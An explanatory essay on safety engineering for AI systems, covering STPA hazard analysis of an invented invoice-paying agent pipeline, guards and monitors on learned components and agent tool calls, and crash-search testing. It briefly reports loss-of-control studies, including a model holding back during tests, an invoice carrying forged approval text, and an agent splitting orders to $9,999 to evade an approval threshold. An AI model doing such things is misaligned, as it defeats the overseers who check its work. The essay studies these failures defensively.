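Each controller also has a process model, which is its internal picture of whatever it controls. In STAMP, many accidents come from a process model that does not match reality. Leveson and Thomas describe an automatic brake that should slow an aircraft after landing. While the anti-skid function is working, the wheel speed sensor may briefly, and correctly, read zero. If the brake controller's process model then treats the aircraft as stationary, the controller will stop braking while the aircraft is still moving fast.

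Poor feedback can also cause damage that seems to come from a weak component. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. An engineer looking only at the pedals might have missed this and ordered stronger ones.

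### The four steps, applied to the invoice pipeline

The invented invoice pipeline is small enough to show how STPA works. Engineers begin by listing losses, which can be anything the people involved want to avoid losing, including money and reputation. The company might list losing money and losing a supplier. The engineers then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- An order is at the bank to pay someone money that the company does not owe them.
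- A genuine debt is unpaid after its due date.

Neither hazard mentions a model. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage because a hazard such as "the reader makes a mistake" would narrow the search too early. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "the company must pay only what it owes".

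Next, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback comes back. In the invoice pipeline, the accounts staff set the rules for the orchestrator, which instructs the payment agent, which sends orders to the bank. The checker can approve or block an order. The reader only supplies the information on which the others act, much like a sensor.

Drawing the diagram can expose a problem before any further analysis. In the pipeline as designed, the orchestrator can order payments but receives no record of those the bank has already made. Without that feedback, it can order a second payment when a reminder arrives with a new invoice number.

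In the third step, the engineers go through every command and look for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context by being given, withheld, mistimed or wrongly prolonged. The table gives an example of each kind:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example in the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The payment agent sends no order for a genuine invoice that is due today |
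| Given | The payment agent sends an order for goods that the company has already paid for |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The payment agent sends an order before the checker has reviewed it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The orchestrator lifts its hold on a disputed invoice before the supplier has replied |

A single payment order has no duration, so the last row uses the orchestrator's hold instead. Every row includes a context because sending a payment is dangerous only in some circumstances. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds provably complete, but this applies to the categories and not to the entries. An analyst who never thinks of reminders with new invoice numbers can fill in all four rows and still miss the double payment.

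The analysis assumes the worst case, so the engineers list an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it. For example, they list wrong payments even though the checker should catch them.

Finally, the engineers write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. A controller might break down, follow a bad rule, obey a bad command from another controller, or have a wrong process model. A wrong process model usually results from feedback that is false, late, misinterpreted or missing from the design. Commands can also go wrong after a controller has given them. For example, the payment agent might send one correct order, lose the connection before the bank confirms it, and send the order again.

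The same step also covers attackers, whom ISO 21448 leaves out. The engineers ask how someone could deliberately cause each scenario, for instance by forging feedback. In the invoice pipeline, they would consider an invoice containing text that looks like an internal note of approval.

### A wrong payee who passes every check

Suppose the company makes two sensible changes to the pipeline. First, because criminals sometimes alter the account numbers on emailed invoices, the company stops paying the account printed on the invoice. Instead, the reader replaces the supplier's name, which might appear as "HARLOW METALS LTD." or "Harlow Metals Limited", with the closest entry in the company's register of suppliers, and takes the account number from that entry. Second, to save money, the company stops sending the checker the original invoice and sends only the reader's short record of it.

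An invoice then arrives from Harlow Metals (Leeds) Ltd, a new supplier that is not in the register and is unrelated to Harlow Metals Ltd. The reader picks the closest entry, as its instructions require, and records Harlow Metals Ltd and its account. The orchestrator schedules the payment. The checker compares the proposed payment with the record, and the name, amount and account all match, so the payment agent pays the wrong company.

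Every model did what its makers intended. With only the first change, the checker would still have had the original invoice and could have noticed the different name. With only the second change, the reader would have copied the Leeds company's name and account from the invoice, and the money would have gone to the right place. The reader would probably get excellent results if tested alone, because nearly all the variations it removes are different spellings of the same name.

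STPA leads to this scenario through the question of why the checker might approve a payment to the wrong payee. Its process model was wrong because it had no feedback about the name on the invoice. Reversing the unsafe action gives the safety constraint:

*The checker must not approve a payment unless the account belongs to the company that issued the invoice.*

To meet this constraint, the checker needs evidence of the issuer's identity that has not passed through the reader, such as the tax number on the original document. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when prevention fails. In this case, such a constraint might be that if an order for the wrong payee reaches the bank, the company must detect and cancel it before the money leaves.

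The checker may still break the constraint, because a language model can receive the original invoice and overlook the word "Leeds". The company could reduce that risk by having ordinary code compare the tax number with the one in the register and hold the payment if they differ.

### Following the causes into training

A developer instructed the reader to choose the closest entry, and an analysis that covers only the running system could easily miss that. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two of the papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and all of them treated each learned model as a single block.

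Their extension, DeepSTPA, fills both gaps. It treats developers as controllers whose control actions include preparing data, choosing settings and approving the trained model. It also divides the model into layers and examines what each layer passes to the next.

DeepSTPA was demonstrated on an automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Ordinary STPA can identify the unsafe action "the braking component does not give the correct signal". DeepSTPA traced this to possible mistakes in development, such as a reward function that omits one of the system's secondary goals, or badly chosen training settings. It also identified a layer of the network that might scan its input too coarsely and lose important detail. The suggested remedies included more varied training data and additional rewards.

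A second case study covered an object detector on an underwater vehicle, but the paper presents only the braking results. Qi, Dong and their co-authors rated DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as partial, but they rated DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. They developed DeepSTPA themselves, and they gave no counts of the hazards each method found. The paper also reports no test of whether the remedies improved the braking. Most of the remedies are standard advice that an experienced developer would probably follow anyway.

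Analysing development seems more useful for the invoice pipeline than analysing layers. An engineer can treat "use the closest entry in the register" as a command, ask when it would be dangerous, and quickly identify the case of a supplier who is not in the register. But if the company rents its models from another firm, it can analyse only its own instructions and any training it does itself. It cannot inspect the original training data or the layers.

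### What STPA has found in AI systems

Two recent studies use STPA to examine how people might lose control of AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyses a generic arrangement in which human controllers supervise a process that contains an AI. For each part of the control loop, it lists how the AI's characteristics could cause problems.

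Many of the entries concern human supervisors with wrong process models. The supervisors may believe that a model pursues the goal they intended, when its training rewarded something slightly different. They may underestimate its abilities because it held back during tests, or overestimate them and give it work it cannot do. Other entries concern the supervisors' response. A model may act too fast for them to react, or a company may depend on it so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off.

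Barrett and colleagues tried their list on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The supervisors' possible unsafe actions matched the four kinds: failing to withdraw an agent that works badly, updating one that needs no update, withdrawing one too late, and wrongly putting one back into service. Much of the generic list applied to this case, which suggests the list is a good source of prompts. But the case was invented, and the researchers did not compare their results with another method's. They also left out systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, and systems without a single controller. Many teams of language-model agents fall into at least one of these groups.

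Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found that a correct intervention may come too late, and questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with the agent's actions. Using one of the related methods, which looks for gaps in a system's early description, they also found that the public documents name someone with the authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody with the authority to reduce it. They acknowledge that a real company may have such a person without saying so in public.

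In the third study, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a working piece of software, their own tool for drafting STPA analyses with a language model. The tool is a compound AI system. Its controllers are the language model, a set of automatic checks, a step that compares the answers of several models, a gate that blocks the export of faulty reports, and a human engineer. The hazards they found included a call to the model that leaves no record, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis.

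Tetteh and colleagues derived 21 principles from these hazards for how the model should write an analysis and 8 for the machinery around it, and linked each principle to code that enforces it. They then had language models analyse the tool, and used a keyword search to count how many principles appeared in the results. A strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all 8 of the others. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covered 12 of the writing principles and 3 of the others. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor.

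The scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear, because the models' instructions already contained all 29 principles. The models were not simply copying them, since the weaker pair mentioned none of the 8 machinery principles when it analysed three physical systems with the same instructions. But it covered more of those 8 when its instructions contained no principles, averaging 4.7 over three runs, against 3 with the full set. The score therefore depended on the instructions as well as the models' ability.

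The benefit was clearer in a separate test, for which the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analyses, for example by encouraging the model to invent a safety standard. Adding the 21 writing principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The other 8 principles made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because they govern matters the requests did not test, such as record-keeping.

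### How much depends on the analyst

Different analysts can examine the same system and identify different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, since someone has to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and what counts as a controller. The method also takes time to learn. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a course of about 40 hours of practical instruction, after which participants must meet 25 criteria by analysing a real system.

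Results from the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the differences can be. Five language models used it to analyse an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. The software automatically created a slot for each combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action, so the difference must come from how many controllers and commands each model put in the control structure and how many slots it dismissed as not applicable. The study had no human experts for comparison, so human analysts may differ by more or less than the models did, but they have to make the same choices.

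Defenders of STPA reply that the method makes these judgements visible. Each constraint links back to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can see where a doubtful decision entered the analysis and challenge it. Leveson and Thomas add that later steps can make up for some mistakes. If an analyst draws a command as feedback, they will overlook it in the third step but will usually find the same scenario in the fourth, when they examine the feedback.

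That is a good answer for anything in the diagram, but it is less convincing for what the analyst left out, because reviewers can't examine a connection that isn't shown. An analyst working from the original design of the invoice pipeline would draw an arrow from the invoice to the checker and probably never find the wrong-payee scenario. A team can guard against this by comparing the diagram with logs of what each model actually received. This is easier with language-model agents than with people in an office, because scaffolds can record those inputs automatically.

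The evidence is also mixed on whether STPA saves time. Leveson and Thomas report that it takes much less time and money than older methods, but in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students found it the most thorough of three methods but also the slowest.

### No probabilities

STPA does not calculate how likely an accident is, and car makers need such figures for their acceptance criteria and for the residual risk in a safety case. A manager given a list of 183 unsafe actions also has little idea where to start, although each action is linked to a loss and some losses are worse than others.

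Leveson and Thomas reply that the missing numbers would often be made up. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of similar valves, but no such record exists for a design flaw in new software. People are also bad at judging the likelihood of rare events, and Leveson and Thomas have seen teams on real projects wrongly dismiss plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. They cite a lithium-ion aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

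Carlucci and colleagues make a similar argument about catastrophic loss of control over AI. No such event has happened, nobody has an established way to divide the path to one into measurable steps, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are still immature.

These replies are strong for rare and unprecedented accidents but much weaker for ordinary ones. A company that processes thousands of invoices a month can count its wrong payments. Engineers can use STPA to decide what to count, such as how often the checker approves a payment to someone other than the issuer. They can then measure that rate in tests and in use, as MoSAFE's developers do with missed detections. The two approaches can work together, but STPA alone cannot show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

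### Agents that change the control structure

An STPA diagram describes a system at one point in time. An orchestrator that can create agents, write tools or change another agent's instructions can make the diagram out of date within minutes, and the analysis based on it may no longer apply.

Engineers faced a version of this problem before language-model agents became common. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended STPA to systems that change their own behaviour or structure while running. They divide such a system into a part that does the work and a part that makes the changes, and treat the second part as a set of controllers. Engineers can then analyse each change like any other control action. For example, it would be unsafe for the orchestrator to add a second payment agent while the first is still working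 through the same queue, because both might pay the same invoices.

Diemert and Weber sort changes by what engineers can establish in advance. The examples here come from the invoice pipeline:

| Type | What engineers know in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect any safety-critical function | The orchestrator changes the layout of its weekly summary |
| I | Every available option is safe in all conditions | The orchestrator switches between two readers that engineers have approved for every kind of invoice |
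| II | Each option is safe under stated conditions, which the system must check first | The orchestrator skips human approval for a small payment if the supplier has been in the register for a year |
| III | The options are unknown, or nobody can show in advance that they are safe | The orchestrator creates an agent with instructions it has just written |

They applied the method to three self-adaptive systems from earlier research and concluded that it works for such systems. This largely answers the objection for the first three types, because engineers can analyse the possible changes beforehand. But a Type III system has to assess each new option while it is running. In a team of language-model agents, another model would probably make that assessment, and its judgement would also need assurance.

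Engineers can instead put the most important constraints where the orchestrator cannot alter them. The bank tool could accept orders only from the original payment agent, and only with the checker's approval. If ordinary code enforces that rule and no agent can edit the code, the rule holds no matter how many agents the orchestrator creates. Researchers have enforced rules derived from STPA on an agent that manages a calendar. But a rule at the bank tool controls only what passes through that tool. If the orchestrator creates an agent to negotiate with suppliers by email, that agent could agree to a higher price, and the company would owe the money.

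## The case for guarding models with simpler, verifiable parts

Some safety engineers would rest the whole safety case on rules like the one at the bank tool, which ordinary code enforces and no agent can edit. They doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough to give strong assurance about it, so they design the system to stay safe even when that component is wrong. They do this with guards, which are parts that check or limit what other parts may do. The best guards are simple enough for engineers to verify fully.

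Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with efforts to make the models themselves trustworthy through better training and testing. They welcome those efforts, but do not think better training and testing can yet support a claim that a dangerous failure will happen no more than, say, once in a million uses.

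### Why testing is not enough

An airliner is allowed about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If engineers test a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about 50%. To support that rate, they would need about a billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

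Aircraft makers can manage with less testing because they have examined the design and the code, and have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with this prior confidence, n hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more hours without one. Engineers also don't have to cover the fleet's whole life at once. If a new type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to begin, and ten copies could complete that in six weeks. The first year's experience then supports the prediction for the second year.

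Engineers do not get this head start with a learned component, because they cannot inspect the reasons for its behaviour. Fixing faults as they appear may not help much either. In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby take from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults that each show up once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each show up once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses, but after a billion uses, developers have seen all of the first system's faults and only about 1% of the second's.

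This argument concerns systems that must almost never fail. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing can support weaker claims if the tests are a random sample of real use. A company that can tolerate one wrong payment in 1,000 could test its invoice pipeline directly.

### Guards in vehicles

The simplest example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the drone reaches the edge. The safety case then doesn't depend on how well the AI flies.

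Car makers can fit this arrangement into ISO 26262. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a design in which a separate monitor stops the learned component or replaces its output with a safe value. The monitor must meet the safety level that the component would otherwise have needed, such as ASIL D, and the component itself needs only ordinary quality management. Engineers must also show that the monitor and the component are sufficiently independent, by looking for shared causes of failure and for ways that a failure in one could cause a failure in the other.

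A self-driving car is harder to guard than the drone because the guard needs the positions of other people. If it uses the same list of objects as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the list omits. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so the tracker never worked out her path. A guard that relied on that tracker would have had no path to check.

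The guard could instead use its own simple sensor and slam on the brakes when something is close ahead. Engineers could verify such a guard, but it would be crude. It would do little about a car coming from the side, and it would brake hard for an empty cardboard box.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs it efficiently, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if those limits fail. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance, and the second system makes costly shutdowns rare. In a car, the second layer could be another learned system with its own perception and a more cautious view of the road. It might not recognise the cardboard box, but it would detect an obstruction early enough to change lanes before the emergency brake reacted. Nobody has to prove that this layer is highly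 reliable, because it only needs to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to accept.

### Finding where errors become dangerous

A monitor also needs a criterion for when to step in, because many of a detector's errors are harmless. For example, a car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian will still stop. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) looks for the boundary between errors that a car can tolerate and errors that lead it into danger.

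The researchers tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator and required the car to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front. They replaced the obstacle detector's output with invented sequences of obstacles instead of waiting for it to make mistakes, so the boundary they found applies to any detector in that car. Each test combined seven facts about the scenario, such as the weather and the shape of the road, with up to 22 numbers describing the detector's output.

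The boundary is probabilistic, partly because CARLA moves its pedestrians at random. The researchers counted a combination as lying on the boundary if about 10% of similar combinations broke the rule. Each simulation took about five minutes, which limited each search to about 1,300 simulations. Their method evolves two populations, one of scenarios and one of detector outputs, and keeps the members that produce results near the boundary when paired. When points had to be moderately close to the boundary, it found an average of 248 distinct ones, compared with 83 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 5 for random search. When the researchers required points to be much closer, the ordinary genetic algorithm did better, and at the strictest setting no method found any.

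A few hundred points are useful for designing a monitor, but they are sparse in a 29-dimensional space, and the monitor still has to assess all the points between them.

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tested monitors that predict safety violations before they happen. One of their systems steers an aircraft along a runway, using a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 5 m of the line. The monitor takes the network's recent estimates, the aircraft's actual distance from the line and conditions such as cloud cover, and forecasts a range of distances for the next few moments. It raises an alarm if the pessimistic end of that range is beyond 5 m. The best forecasting model was most accurate when it looked only as far ahead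 as the system needed to react.

That monitor is a deep neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby would not count it as an assured guard. It could serve as a middle layer, with a simple check on the aircraft's satellite position behind it.

### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

Guards for language-model agents usually sit between the model and its tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has tools to list events, change an event and send an email.

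A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the people at the meeting about the change and mentions the appointment. There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended. The harm comes from passing one tool's output to another.

A second language model could check outgoing emails for sensitive details, but it might not realise that the title of an appointment is sensitive, or it might block harmless messages. Doshi and colleagues wanted a guarantee. Using an adapted form of STPA, they derived two requirements:

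- Notification emails must include only essential details of the event, and no private information, such as the reason for a change, unless the user authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify the other attendees.

Software cannot check words like "essential" and "promptly", so the researchers turned each requirement into a stricter rule. The first became a rule about information flow, under which everything about an event is private to its attendees, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information its recipient is not allowed to know. Bob is not attending the appointment, so he may not learn anything about it, and applying the rule doesn't require anyone to recognise a disease.

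The second became a rule about order: the agent must follow every change to an event directly with one email to each attendee.

Doshi and colleagues then sort actions into four tiers:

| Tier | What the guard does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | Private information may not reach the email tool |
| Require | Demands a further action | After changing an event, the agent must email each attendee once |
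| Allow | Lets the action through without asking | The first notice to each attendee needs no approval |
| Confirm | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

The first rule is hard to apply to a language model because anything the model has read might influence what it writes. Blocking all emails once the agent has listed the user's events would be cautious, but the agent has to list events to find a clash, and the second rule requires an email after every change, so the agent could never move a meeting without breaking a rule. A better solution is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Developers who accept a little more risk could allow emails that follow an approved template.

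### What the formal check proves

Doshi and colleagues described the agent, its tools and its messages in Alloy, a logic-based modelling language. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen size for any that break a stated condition. It quickly found sequences in which private information ended up in an email when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants under the rules.

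This is much stronger than passing a set of tests, because the search covers every case within its limits. But the result applies only to the model in Alloy, up to the chosen size. If the limit were ten steps, the search would miss a leak that needed eleven. Alloy's users accept this because most design mistakes show up in small examples.

The check also assumes the labels on the data are correct. If the calendar tool labels the appointment's title "public", the check allows an email containing it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, currently makes such labels optional and advises developers not to trust them. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to have labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is verified. A label of "unsure" would send the decision to the user. A company can probably rely on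 labels for tools it built itself, but would need some form of certification for tools built by others. The researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a running agent.

The "require" tier has a further problem. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a guard on tool calls can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment, so that the guard can refuse the action that would cause it. A guard therefore can't enforce "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because nothing has gone wrong when the payment goes out, and the guard can't take it back afterwards. In the calendar example, a guard can refuse every other action until the agent has sent its notices, but it can't make the model write them. If the agent stops after moving the meeting, Bob won't know about the change and will turn up at noon. Ordinary code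 could avoid this by sending a standard notice itself.

Another option is to check the agent's plan before the agent acts. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its plan in a restricted programming language, and a verifier checks that every route to a successful finish includes the required steps. A monitor then checks each tool call as the agent works, because the model may depart from its plan.

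### What rules on tool calls leave out

The tool calls of a language-model agent are easier to guard than a car in one respect, because they contain exact values, such as an amount and an account number. Ray points out that a guard can enforce a daily limit on payments to one recipient, or stop all messages once the user withdraws permission, without judging anything. But a person or a program has to judge whether an email contains personal data. If another language model does this, the guarantee is only as good as that model's judgement, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

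Even exact values are not enough for a guard to verify what has happened outside the system. In the invoice pipeline, code at the bank tool can compare an account number with the register of suppliers, but it can check whether the goods arrived only if the warehouse records deliveries somewhere the agents cannot alter.

Rules also cover only the hazards that someone thought of. Alloy can find an unexpected way to break a rule, but it can't detect a missing rule. He and colleagues checked their rules against each written policy clause by clause, and still had to correct some rules and add others when they audited their results. They report that their agents followed the rules in 100% of 207 tasks, while no alternative exceeded 93%. But they measured this with the same rules that the monitor enforces, so the figure confirms that the monitor works but is little evidence that the rules were complete.

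Many of the harms a language agent can cause come from what it says. When an agent agrees to a supplier's higher price by email, the tool call looks normal because it sends one message to the right address. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, but it does not cover policies about what an agent may say.

### What rules cost

Strict rules also block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues tested a banking agent that could pay only people whom the user had named or who appeared in past transactions. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, the guard refused because the account number appeared only in the bill. The same rule would stop the invoice pipeline from paying any new supplier. Without an attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance.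 They also cite results for CaMeL, which tracks where an agent's data came from. It lost between 3 and 32 percentage points, depending on the underlying model.

Some of the drawbacks come from badly written rules. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no user could have logged in. Simple automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the rules proposed for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. These mistakes also affect safety, because *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports from field testing that rules that are too narrow lead developers to switch the protection off altogether.

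A guard can also make an agent more useful by stopping a mistake that would have ruined the rest of the task. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), Yu and colleagues report that four short checks in ordinary code raised a small model's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Telling the agent why the guard refused also helps. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents recovered from 48 blocked actions, up from 34, when the guard named the broken rule and added a hint. Guarded agents made no forbidden calls, compared with at least 33 by unguarded agents, and task success did not change significantly.

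He and colleagues report the largest gains, with agents that can fall back on a verified plan when the monitor blocks a call. Using Claude Opus 4.6, their system completed 90.4% of retail tasks without breaking a rule, against 46.5% for the best alternative. Even counting tasks in which the agent broke a rule, no alternative completed more than 53.5%. On long tasks involving files and documents, however, the guarded agent completed 18.6% and the unguarded one 30.2%, though the unguarded agent broke a rule in most of the tasks it completed. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task from 32 cents without a guard to about 80 cents.

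These results suggest that guards need not make an agent much less useful when its work follows written procedures, as airline bookings and returns do. He and colleagues formalised each set of rules in only a few hours. Formalising rules for an agent with no fixed procedures would take far longer, if it were possible at all.

### Giving the agent less to do

Doshi and colleagues accept this limit and restrict their approach to agents with one narrow task, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. They argue that developers should decide how much autonomy an agent gets based on the harm it could do. In high-stakes settings, developers may give an agent very little autonomy or not use one at all.

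Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the operator of a driverless shuttle bus could give it a separate track, so that it doesn't need the sophisticated perception required to share the road with pedestrians. They also want guards for language models to sit outside the model, because safeguards inside it depend on the same reading of the situation as the model's own decisions. They want developers to design these guards once they know the application, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know which hazards the finished product will have.

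In the invoice pipeline, for example, the bank tool could pay only registered suppliers, and a member of staff would approve each new one after checking its tax number. The agents could draft replies about disputed charges, but a person would send them. These measures would remove several of the hazards, but they would take some staff time and depend on staff reading what they approve. People who see too many requests for confirmation soon stop paying attention, so Doshi and colleagues want to ask the user only when a decision could lead to an actual loss.

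Reducing autonomy works less well for a company that bought an agent to handle unexpected requests, because each restriction that makes the agent easier to guard also stops it from doing some of the work it was meant to do.

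## The case for testing the assembled system

A company that wants its agent to handle unexpected requests can run the whole system many times, in as many situations as it can arrange, and count the failures. People who favour this approach think nobody understands the interactions among learned models well enough to predict their effects by tracing errors back through the parts or drawing a control diagram.

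An experiment on driving software shows how hard such predictions would be. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) repeated 100 successful simulated drives with random errors added to one module's output. Resizing or shifting the detector's boxes by up to 50% made only 19% of the drives fail. Errors of up to half a metre in the predicted paths of other road users made 17% fail, and errors of up to a metre made 45% fail. Nobody could have predicted these failure rates from the modules' accuracy scores, because the rates depend on where the other cars are and what the planner does next.

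### Searching for crashes

Most random simulated drives end without incident, so engineers use search algorithms to find the dangerous ones. An evolutionary search runs a set of scenarios, scores each one, and builds the next set by combining and altering scenarios from the last. After many rounds, the scenarios are much more dangerous than those in the first set.

In *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) applied such a search to Apollo, with all its modules running on a simulated San Francisco road. Each scenario sets the movements of the other vehicles and pedestrians. This multi-objective search gives each scenario two scores. One measures how close Apollo came to a safety violation, and the other measures how much the movements differ from those in earlier tests. Without the second score, the search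 might find the same crash hundreds of times.

The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4, write the first set of scenarios. Whenever the best scenarios stopped changing between rounds, GPT-4 received examples that had and had not caused violations, and wrote new scenarios.

In 24 hours, the search ran an average of 3,756 scenarios and found 313 violations, or one for every 12 scenarios. An earlier method called MOSAT found one for every 62. The researchers sorted the violations into types by the mistake inside Apollo that led to them. Their method found ten types, including all six that MOSAT found. Most of the benefit came from the new scenarios that GPT-4 wrote during the search. The method found only six types without them, but it still found all ten when it kept them and started from a random set of scenarios.

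All ten failure types appeared within the first 14 hours. Apollo may still have had others, since MOSAT also stopped finding new types after about 19 hours, with at least four still undiscovered. A search may stop finding new failures because of its own limits, even when the system has more.

### Finding the module responsible

Developers who find 313 violations also need to know what to repair. Wang and colleagues developed MoDitector, a method that searches for crashes in which one chosen module makes errors while the others work properly. They tested it on the Pylot driving system in the CARLA simulator, starting from four situations: joining a motorway, leaving one, and turning left or right at a junction without signals.

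After each run, MoDitector measures every module's errors. It compares the detector's boxes with the true positions in the simulator, giving nearby objects more weight. It judges each of the other modules on the input that module received. For example, if the detector placed a car half a metre too far left, MoDitector shifts the car's true path by the same amount before comparing it with the predicted path. It counts a planner error only if the planned path runs into the predicted position of something the system has detected. For the control module, it compares the self-driving car's planned position and speed with its actual ones.

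A scenario's score rises with the chosen module's errors and falls with the average error of the other modules. It also rises the closer the car comes to another object. MoDitector makes small changes to the speeds and weather in high-scoring scenarios and gives the vehicles new routes in low-scoring ones.

Across all four modules, MoDitector found about 217 crashes of the kind it was looking for. The best alternative found 79, another search method found 74, and random testing found 70, so searching for crashes in general was hardly better than random testing at exposing a particular module's errors. The comparison may favor MoDitector because it needs a separate search for each module, while a single undirected search can find errors in all four.

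The researchers checked whether MoDitector had identified the right module by rerunning each crash with that module's output corrected. This prevented about 89% of the crashes attributed to perception or prediction, which is good evidence that those modules were responsible. It also prevented every crash attributed to planning or control, but in those cases the "correct" output was to brake immediately, which might prevent a crash whatever its cause.

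MoDitector also counts only errors in the last half second before a crash. In the invented example of the car that hits a stationary lorry at 4 m/s, the car brakes for about 2.7 seconds before the impact. Both of the detector's misses happened before the braking began, so MoDitector would not count them.

Its biggest limitation for studying interaction failures is that it discards any crash in which two or more modules made errors. When the researchers first tried the two older search methods, 190 of the 265 crashes found by one and 47 of the 98 found by the other did not fit the definition of a single-module crash, usually because several modules had erred. Developers can more easily repair a module that fails alone, but the discarded crashes are the most likely to involve harmful interactions between modules. Wang and colleagues plan to extend the method to cover these crashes.

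### Six ways for a team of agents to fail

Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute in Australia, set out how an organisation could test a team of language-model agents that it controls. They list six ways in which such a team can fail:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent makes a mistake, and the agents after it build on that mistake.
- **Communication failures:** an agent misreads, forgets or ignores what another agent wrote.
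- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models make the same mistake at the same time.
- **Conformity bias:** agents agree with a wrong claim until the whole group treats it as settled.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, wants or will do.
- **Mixed motives:** agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense.

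Some of these failures take many steps to develop. In one example, one agent tries to keep a shop's shelves full, and another tries to limit the cash tied up in stock. The first agent orders more, so the second delays its orders. The first marks every order as critical, so the second demands the finance chief's approval for anything over $10,000. The first then splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999, and the shop loses its bulk discounts. An engineer who tested either agent on a single order would see nothing wrong.

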